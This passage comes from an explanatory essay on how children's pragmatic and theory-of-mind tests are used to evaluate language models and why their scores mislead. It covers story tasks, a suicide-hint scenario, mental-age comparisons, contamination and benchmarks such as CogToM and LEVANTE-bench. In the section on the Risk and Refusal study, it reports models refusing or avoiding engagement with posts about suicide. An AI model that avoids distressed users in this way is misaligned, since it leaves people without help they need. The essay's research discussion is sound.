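Listing the options and accepting only one answer also removes much of the uncertainty of real conversation. In one scenario that Chun and colleagues wrote, someone whose sibling keeps cancelling plans tells him it's fine to go out and offers to make dinner again, adding, "don't worry about me." Asked to name the speaker's emotion, three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. Because the test needed one official answer, another reviewer settled on sadness. The sibling doesn't have to decide which emotion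 it is, because he can ask, "Do you mind if I go?" An observer can't ask, and story tests give no credit for resolving doubt this way.

### Four steps to a good reply

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to find a new home for his dog by Friday, and adds that he has already given away his record collection. A good reply depends on four steps:

1. Notice. The records have nothing to do with the dog, so the man may have mentioned them for a reason.
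2. Infer. He may be moving abroad, or he may be planning to end his life.
3. Weigh. A move is more likely, but missing a suicide plan could cost him his life, while a kind question would cost him a few seconds.
4. Act. The model helps with the dog, asks what is happening on Friday and asks whether he is all right.

Story tasks mostly test the ability to infer. The Conversational Violations Test comes closest to testing whether a child notices something odd, but the experimenter tells the child beforehand that one of the two answers is silly. Children weigh consequences when they rate how much trouble a loophole will cause, but only for a story character, and the story's meaning is already clear. Of the tests described so far, the ring experiment comes closest to requiring action. In that experiment, a model that scored 100% on identifying the user's intent usually handed over a single ring.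 Success can vary even within a single step, since the models in the irony study judged speakers' intentions well but still called lies ironic.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how help with interpreting or responding to a post affects a model's reply. They gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm from three collections. Some prompts included labels describing what the post expressed, and some included a response protocol that the researchers had developed with clinicians. GPT-5-nano then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

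On the Reddit posts, the labels made faulty replies significantly more common in four of the eight models and did not make them significantly less common in any. With the labels, for example, the share of posts that Llama-3.1-8B refused or avoided engaging with fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection.

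With the labels, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies to posts from X that were inattentive fell from 11.9% to 6.2%, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the study, inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and advice to escalate when this wasn't appropriate.

These results fit the finding by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues that models can label a message as a crisis and still answer it badly. But they don't show that inference is unimportant. The Reddit posts came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, where many writers presumably state those thoughts openly, so the labels may have added little to the text. The labels on those posts also named themes such as loneliness, which is less useful than stating plainly that the writer may be suicidal. The researchers helped write the protocol and also adapted the list of faults, so part of the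 protocol's benefit may come from overlap between the two.

### Why a near-perfect score cannot rank models by safety

The best models now make almost no mistakes on several story tests. Suppose a story test measures only the ability to infer, and two models have the following invented success rates in risky conversations. Each rate applies only when the model has succeeded at the earlier steps.

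| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that something may be wrong | 60% | 90% |
| Infers what it may be | 98% | 95% |
| Weighs the risks and acts well | 70% | 90% |
| Good replies (product of the three) | 41% | 77% |

Model A scores three points higher than model B on the story test, but B gives good replies almost twice as often. Even if A made every inference correctly, only 42% of its replies would be good, because most of its bad replies have other causes.

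The test may not even rank the two models correctly on inference. With 40 independent stories, B would equal or beat A about a third of the time by luck. Researchers would need nearly 600 stories per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 95%.

In *SimpleToM*, models that were similarly good at judging what characters knew differed widely in predicting what those characters would do. GPT-5, GPT-4 and o1-preview all scored above 95% on knowledge. O1-preview predicted behaviour correctly 84.1% of the time, whereas the other two scored at least 30 points lower on behaviour than on knowledge.

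High scores also make it hard to learn whether an ability matters. Matthews and colleagues point out that if every child can manage some step in a conversation, scores for that step won't correlate with anything, whether or not the step is necessary. Similarly, a near-zero correlation between perfect story scores and safe replies would not prove that inference is irrelevant to safety.

### What story tasks do better

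When a model replies badly in a crisis conversation, it is hard to tell why. The model may have missed the hint, misread it, misjudged the risk or followed a poor rule about what to say. A story task can isolate one of these possibilities. The wrong answers also help identify the problem, since a model that keeps choosing the literal option has a different problem from one that interprets an offer of help as hostile.

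Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment by Nilsen and Graham in which children had to work out which object a speaker meant. Sometimes the children could see an object that the speaker couldn't. In those cases, children who were worse at suppressing an impulse more often chose an object the speaker couldn't have meant. When the speaker could see everything, the children's self-control made no measurable difference. The controlled task therefore allowed the researchers to link self-control to setting aside one's own view, and not just to following instructions. That distinction would be very hard to draw from a recording of ordinary conversation.

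Low scores on story tasks are also more informative than high ones. A model that can't explain a hint when asked about it directly will probably not respond well to a similar hint in the middle of a conversation. Once researchers have ruled out a problem with the answer format, they can use a story test to identify some models that are likely to fail, but the test doesn't show that the rest are safe.

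### A study that would test the link

The missing study would give the same models matched stories and conversations. Clinicians could write 100 situations in which someone hints at danger, and prepare each in four versions:

- a story about two people, with a question about what the speaker means and a list of answers
- the same story and question, with an open answer
- the speaker's words as a message to the model, with an open question about what the sender means
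- the message alone, to which the model simply replies

Each version changes one feature of the one before it, so a sharp fall in performance would show which feature causes the difficulty. Every situation would also need a harmless counterpart. In the example above, the man might say that he is emigrating on Friday and can't take his dog. A model that expressed alarm at both messages would get no credit for noticing the danger. Clinicians would rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and would accept any reply that met the person's needs.

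The study would need about 45 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41 between story scores and safe replies, which is the correlation between the relevance game and parents' ratings. It would need almost 100 to detect a correlation of 0.28. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48, but models from one family resemble each other, so the effective number was smaller. Following their analysis, the study could also check whether story scores predict replies better than general language scores do after accounting for model size and type.

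A correlation would not show what causes the unsafe replies. The researchers could add two versions of the last test, one in which the prompt states what the hint probably means and another that includes a clinicians' protocol, as Goel and colleagues did with more open disclosures. If the explanation alone made replies much safer, difficulty with inference would be a cause of harm, and story tasks would measure a skill that matters for safety. If only the protocol helped, developers could raise a model's story scores without making its replies to the man with the dog any safer.

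## Where the comparison with children breaks down

When a model takes a children's test, readers naturally ask how old a child it resembles. In a well-known example described by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, which put it level with six-year-olds. But the children's results came from earlier studies, so the children and the model had not taken the same test under the same conditions.

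The cases in the earlier sections have similar problems.

| Case | People in the comparison | What the people did | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers | Eight children | Heard puppets and said which answer was silly | Gave each written answer a probability |
| Strange Stories | 37 children aged seven to eight | Read stories and typed answers | Read stories and wrote answers |
| Seven-task test | 374 adults | Chose an option quickly | Chose an option number |
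| Irony, jokes and lies | 300 adults | Rated written stories | Gave probabilities for written stories |
| "Some" | No children on the same items | – | Answered questions about short sentences |
| Loopholes | 78 children aged four to ten | Rated how much trouble a child would be in | Rated the same stories |

Only the tests of odd answers, Strange Stories and loopholes compare models with children on the same or closely related items. The children's results for irony and the word "some" come from separate experiments done years earlier.

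### Unequal task demands

Young children often fail a test because of its task demands and succeed once a researcher removes them. Hu and Frank tested whether such demands also hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They measured the same ability in two ways in 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, the low-demand method used the probability the model gave the last word of a passage. The high-demand method first asked the model which word was most likely to come next. For number puzzles, they compared having the model choose an answer with having it produce one.

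For tasks with right and wrong answers, they expressed the gap between the methods in log-odds:

$$G = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1 - p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1 - p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here p_low is accuracy with low demands and p_high is accuracy with high demands. In an invented example, a small model that scores 70% and 40% has a gap of 1.25, and a larger one that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. Log-odds are useful because percentage differences shrink near 100% whatever the cause.

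Larger models had a significantly smaller gap in three of the four areas tested. The exception was trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and the low-demand methods revealed its abilities earlier.

None of these tests involved irony or hints, so applying the result to pragmatics is an extrapolation. If it does apply, a test with demanding instructions could make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size, when the larger models are only better at following the instructions. Hu and Frank say they don't regard a small model as a model of a young child.

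Task demands can also differ between people and models, as when children have to type their answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat models at judging grammar in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving people and models the same practice, and by testing each ability with a low-demand and a high-demand method.

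### Small samples as norms

The eight children used as the baseline for BabyLMs are an extreme case, but small groups are common in this field. If the scores of children of the same age have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of eight children has a 95% margin of error of about 12.5 points. With 100 children, the margin falls to about three points.

A large sample isn't automatically a norm. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal et al., 2026) uses data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Researchers tested them in schools in Colombia, in a laboratory in Canada and over the internet in German homes. The project does not support comparisons of children's ability between countries because the samples and conditions differ too much. The same differences make a model's place among "eight-year-olds" uncertain.

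The best remedy is to test a new group of children on the same items as the models. Failing that, researchers should at least report how many children the baseline is drawn from, how old they were, what language they spoke, and the baseline's margin of error.

### Tests that models may have read

Contamination is a particular problem with children's tests because the famous ones are widely published. Dhole points out that many books and websites discuss the false-belief story about Sally and Anne. A model may have been trained on hundreds of explanations of the answer that a four-year-old has probably never read.

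Changing the names and objects in a task helps when a model has memorised the original items, but the model can still be familiar with that type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* distinguishes leaked test items from training data that resembles the test. Training on similar data is legitimate, but it can make one family of models look more capable than another. To correct for this, the paper proposes giving every model the same relevant training before the test.

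Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a further problem they call "training away". Developers of closed models can keep adding newly published test items to the training data. Scores then rise, although the model may still work the same way. Researchers can guard against this by keeping some items private, but sending them to a company's model may expose them.

A model may also be tested on items it helped write. *CogToM*, a large theory of mind benchmark from January 2026, evaluates GPT-5.1 among other models, but GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the items and proposed answers. People checked the items, and revised or discarded some of those on which they disagreed with GPT-5.1. This removes bad questions, but it may also remove good ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong.

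### Voice, gaze and shared activity

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, notes that most experiments with children involve more than language. When a puppet says "The milk's all gone", a child can see the cereal and the toast, hear the puppet's tone of voice, and tell from the game that she should hand something over. A written version removes some of these clues and states others outright, which can make the test harder or easier.

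*CogToM* shows how much a task can change when it is adapted into text. One of its tasks comes from a 1974 study of whether young children understand that a person on the other side of an object sees something different. In the written version, a die has a sun, moon, star, cloud, umbrella and snowflake in place of the numbers one to six, and opposite faces add up to seven. The question is what the person opposite you sees if you see the sun. To answer "snowflake", a model has to convert the sun to one, subtract it from seven and convert six back to a picture. Median accuracy on the two tasks in this category was only about 20%, but a model could fail this item even if it understands that people see different things.

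Children also help create the situations they learn from. Technology Networks describes a theory of language learning that emphasises how infants start interactions by pointing, crawling or making sounds, which gives them constant opportunities to learn. In a puppet game, a confused child can likewise look at the experimenter or ask what to do. A model given a finished story and four options has no such opportunity.

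One remedy is to give the original pictures to models that accept images. Another is to read the written version aloud to a second group of children. If they score lower than the children who saw the pictures, putting the pictures into words has changed the task, and the model's low score is no longer evidence that it differs from children.

### The gap in words

Frank estimates that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month. Children who hear little speech may hear a tenth of that. The table compares these estimates with the training text of two models. The figure for Qwen3 comes from the earlier comparison of base models.

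| Learner | Words heard or read, or tokens | Relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 0.1 |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | 1 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 8,300 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 600,000 |

Tokens are often shorter than words, so the ratios are rough. Even so, a child who heard a million words a month would need about three million years to hear 36 trillion.

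Frank suggests three explanations for children's efficiency, and more than one may be true. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and people, or brains that acquire it quickly. Children can connect words with what they see, hear and touch. Much of the language they hear comes from people who are interacting with them, often in simplified speech. He adds that part of the apparent difference may come from the tests, since children usually get simple tasks with plenty of support.

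The amount of text a model was trained on matters a great deal for claims about how pragmatic ability develops, though it hardly matters if the only question is whether the model understands hints. If a six-year-old and a model both explain a white lie correctly, their equal scores are not evidence that they learned to do so in the same way.

BabyLMs learn from an amount of language closer to what children receive, but Frank warns that even the best design might fail without coherent conversation about what is happening around the learner. Existing collections of such conversations are too small to train a large model. A BabyLM may therefore fail a test of politeness because it lacked this kind of conversation, even if it was trained on enough words.

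### Passing late tasks and failing early ones

Children tend to acquire theory of mind skills in a regular order. They first understand that other people may like different things, then that people know only what they have seen or heard, and later how beliefs and complex emotions work. *CogToM*, which compares 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions, includes a sequence of six tasks that follows this order.

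Some models did best on the tasks that children master last. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early and fairly small model, scored 5% on the first task in the sequence and 71% on the last, which involves hidden emotions. In one item from that last task, a boy smiles while his classmates laugh at his essay, and the model has to say how he really feels. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on this task but only 62% on a see-know task, which tests something children understand much earlier, that someone who hasn't seen or heard something may not know about it.

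*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason to expect an unusual order. It argues that we can predict where language models will succeed or fail from their training task, which is predicting the next word of internet text. Novels and advice columns are full of people who hide their feelings, but writers seldom explain that a person who left the room missed what happened next, because readers already know.

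The evidence that GPT-5.1 lacks a basic skill is weak, however, because the see-know items are complicated. The published example has five named characters. One shows the others a picture of where treasure is buried, but one of them is asleep. Then one character leaves, another comes in, and the first shows a second picture. The model must identify which two characters would dig under the maple tree. A four-year-old would probably fail this too. The prompt also told models not to give any reasoning, so they had to keep track of every character without writing out intermediate steps. A fairer test would use two characters, or give the five-character version to children.

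### Why a model has no mental age

A mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. It is useful as a summary only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. The Rasch model, a standard way of scoring tests, makes this assumption explicit. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and predicts that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - \delta}}{1 + e^{\theta - \delta}}$$

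A question with a higher difficulty δ is harder at every level of ability θ. Rearranging the formula gives θ − δ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Ignoring guessing, θ − δ for GPT-5.1 is about 3.2 on hidden emotions and 0.5 on the see-know task. The see-know task is therefore 2.7 units harder for GPT-5.1, although children find it easier. No single value of θ can produce both scores if the difficulties follow the children's order.

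GPT-5.1's hidden-emotions score would correspond to an age of about six or above, while its see-know score would correspond to a much younger age. An average age would describe neither result and could mislead people who use the model. Someone who hears that a chatbot has the social understanding of a nine-year-old will expect it to do everything younger children can, and may not check.

The see-know items may exaggerate this reversal, but the argument doesn't depend on one task. Whenever the tasks that are hard for models differ substantially from those that are hard for children, the choice of tasks determines the mental age assigned to a model.

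Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, asked AI agents to behave like children of particular ages. The agents took ten tests inspired by a standard intelligence test for children. Most still gave the best answers they could, so their scores followed the requested age only weakly or irregularly. Detailed instructions about how children reason and remember helped some of the stronger models match the requested age, but mainly with language. Children's memory was harder to imitate because models lack human-like memory limits. In children, these limits affect many tasks at once, which may be one reason scores on different tasks tend to be correlated at a given age.

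### The same wrong answer for different reasons

In the first task of the *CogToM* sequence, a woman grimaces at a carrot and a cookie, enjoys some broccoli, and then asks for more food. A toddler who offers the woman the cookie may be unable to set aside their own love of cookies. The written version includes the sentence "You really enjoy eating cookies." The model has never eaten one, so if it answers "cookies", it has probably relied too much on that sentence. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something consistently led it to a wrong answer.

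*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses a similar problem with false-belief tests. In the usual test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a person who has seen only the label should expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman changed the test, for example by making the bag transparent, models that had passed the usual version made mistakes. These mistakes may not mean that the models cannot represent beliefs, because a later analysis traced many errors on such altered stories to poor knowledge of the physical world, which a model trained only on text has never seen. Three-year-olds have the opposite difficulty, since they can see what is in a transparent bag but often fail false-belief tests.

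GPT-3.5 did worse at comparing each item in a sequence with an earlier one when the earlier item was further back, and some researchers took this as a memory limit like that of humans. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that such a model may instead have misunderstood the task. When five-year-olds and reasoning models accept "some" where "all" is true, they also seem to do so for different reasons.

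Correct answers are also hard to compare between children and models. In the mirror test, a child who sees a red mark on her reflection and touches her own forehead shows that she recognises herself. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but we can't conclude anything from this about whether children recognise themselves.

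Researchers can often separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. In the transparent bag task, they could add that the person sees the popcorn through the plastic. If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed the original version because it didn't infer that the person could see inside the bag.

### What an average at one age leaves out

Suppose that 20% of answers are correct at age four, 50% at five and 80% at six. These averages could arise if every child improved steadily, or if each child switched suddenly from always failing to always passing, but at different ages. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to look at individual children and preferably retest them as they grow.

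Data from only one age group don't show whether children's scores rise or fall with age. We can't assume that older children do better, because children's understanding of some metonyms seems to decline for a while. So if a model matches the average score of seven-year-olds, we still don't know how that score compares with those of younger or older children.

A series of larger models is not equivalent to a growing child either. In Dhole's benchmark, the BabyLM trained on 100 million words did worse than the one trained on 10 million on seven of the 19 tasks. On one test of causal reasoning, accuracy fell from 82% to 18%. Each task has only 11 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

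The closest equivalent to studying a child's development is testing a single model repeatedly during training, as Hu and Frank did with OLMo. Many developers don't release the intermediate versions this requires.

### How human-centred tests can underrate models

Tests can underrate models as well as overrate them. Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases. The first is to treat every failure as a lack of ability, even when something else may have caused it. A student who fails a mental arithmetic problem may solve it at once with pen and paper. Similarly, a model may fail when it has to answer immediately and succeed when it can write out its reasoning. The *CogToM* prompt ruled out written reasoning, so the test may have underrated GPT-5.1 on the treasure problem.

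The second bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers with a general procedure no person has ever used can still add, whereas a model that had memorised a long list of sums would fail on sums outside the list. On this view, a method should be judged by whether it works in new cases. That is also what matters to someone who wants a chatbot to recognise a hint, but a psychologist who wants to use the model to explain children's development needs evidence that it works in a similar way to children.

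Researchers may also overestimate human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the tendency to judge nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For instance, a researcher might treat a person's mistake as a lapse of attention but the same mistake by a model as proof that it doesn't understand. In the altered theory of mind stories described earlier, people failed half of the variants, so it would have been unreasonable to expect perfect scores from models.

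Children's tasks are still useful for testing models. Developmental psychologists have spent decades finding out why children fail them, and have designed pairs of items that differ in only one respect, such as whether an adult disturbs a row of objects deliberately or by accident. Such pairs can show what a model is responding to, and wrong answers with known causes are more informative than a single score. Researchers can use both the pairs and the wrong answers without assigning the model an equivalent child's age.

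### What LEVANTE-bench adds

*LEVANTE-bench*, published in June 2026, avoids several of these problems. Tan and colleagues gave 22 models that accept images the same kinds of multiple-choice questions that 1,547 children answered. The six tasks cover mathematics, visual patterns, theory of mind, rotating shapes, vocabulary and sentence comprehension, but none tests pragmatics. The theory of mind questions are about beliefs and emotions in stories, and in the sentence task the child matches a sentence to one of four pictures.

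The researchers compared models with children at three levels.

At the level of whole tasks, difficulty for larger models correlated more strongly with difficulty for children, but even for the best models the correlation was weaker than between two random halves of the children. Six tasks are very few for a correlation, and two of them, vocabulary and rotating shapes, account for much of the gap. Models did unusually well on vocabulary, and all of them were close to chance at rotating shapes.

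Within tasks, how hard a question was for children was only weakly related to how hard it was for models. Children's scores on the theory of mind questions differed between simple factual checks, questions about emotions and questions about false beliefs, while models did about equally well on all three. Two groups can therefore get the same total score but do poorly on different questions.

At the level of errors, Tan and colleagues compared how often children and models chose each answer. If d_k is the share of children who chose answer k and m_k the model's share, the difference is

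$$D = \sum_k d_k \ln\frac{d_k}{m_k}$$

D is 0 when the model chooses each answer as often as the children do. Suppose that 50% of children interpret an ironic remark correctly, 40% choose the literal meaning and 5% choose each of two unrelated answers. A model is also right 50% of the time, but it chooses the literal meaning 10% of the time and each unrelated answer 20% of the time. Its D is about 0.42, although its accuracy is the same as the children's.

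In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models resembled less able children, who were often younger, and larger models resembled more able ones. Guessing may explain part of this pattern, which would weaken the case for giving models a mental age. Small models and less able children both guess a lot, so their answers are spread across all the options, while capable models and capable children mostly choose the right one.

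The measure also depends heavily on answers a model never gives. Most models answered each question about ten times, and the researchers replaced any share of zero with 10⁻¹². In the example above, a model that always interpreted the irony correctly would have a D of almost 13. An answer a model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten attempts, so a few more attempts could change D greatly.

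Scores also depend on the prompt. In preliminary tests, one model's theory of mind score ranged from 40.5% to 59.5% across prompts. The researchers chose a short standard prompt for the main comparison, which is fair in one sense but may not elicit every model's best performance. The test materials are also public, so some models' training data may include them.

A version for pragmatics could use the same three levels. Researchers would need recorded remarks, pictures and a large group of children's answers to questions about hints, irony and metaphor. They could then check whether a model that matches eight-year-olds in accuracy also tends to fail on the same remarks and make the same kinds of errors.

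### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Give children and models the same items, with equivalent instructions and practice.
- Test the ability in at least two formats, one with low task demands, and allow models to reason in one condition.
- Report the number, ages and language of the children, with a margin of error that allows for repeated answers from the same child.
- Include new, unpublished items, and don't let a model under test write them.
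- List what the written version removes or adds, such as tone of voice, pictures or a narrator's explanation, and try that version on people.
- Compare individual questions and wrong answers as well as totals.
- Before giving two identical errors the same explanation, change the supposed cause and see whether both errors disappear.
- Use several age groups for any claim about development, and several stages of one model's training.
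- Report which tasks the model passes and fails, and leave out the mental age.
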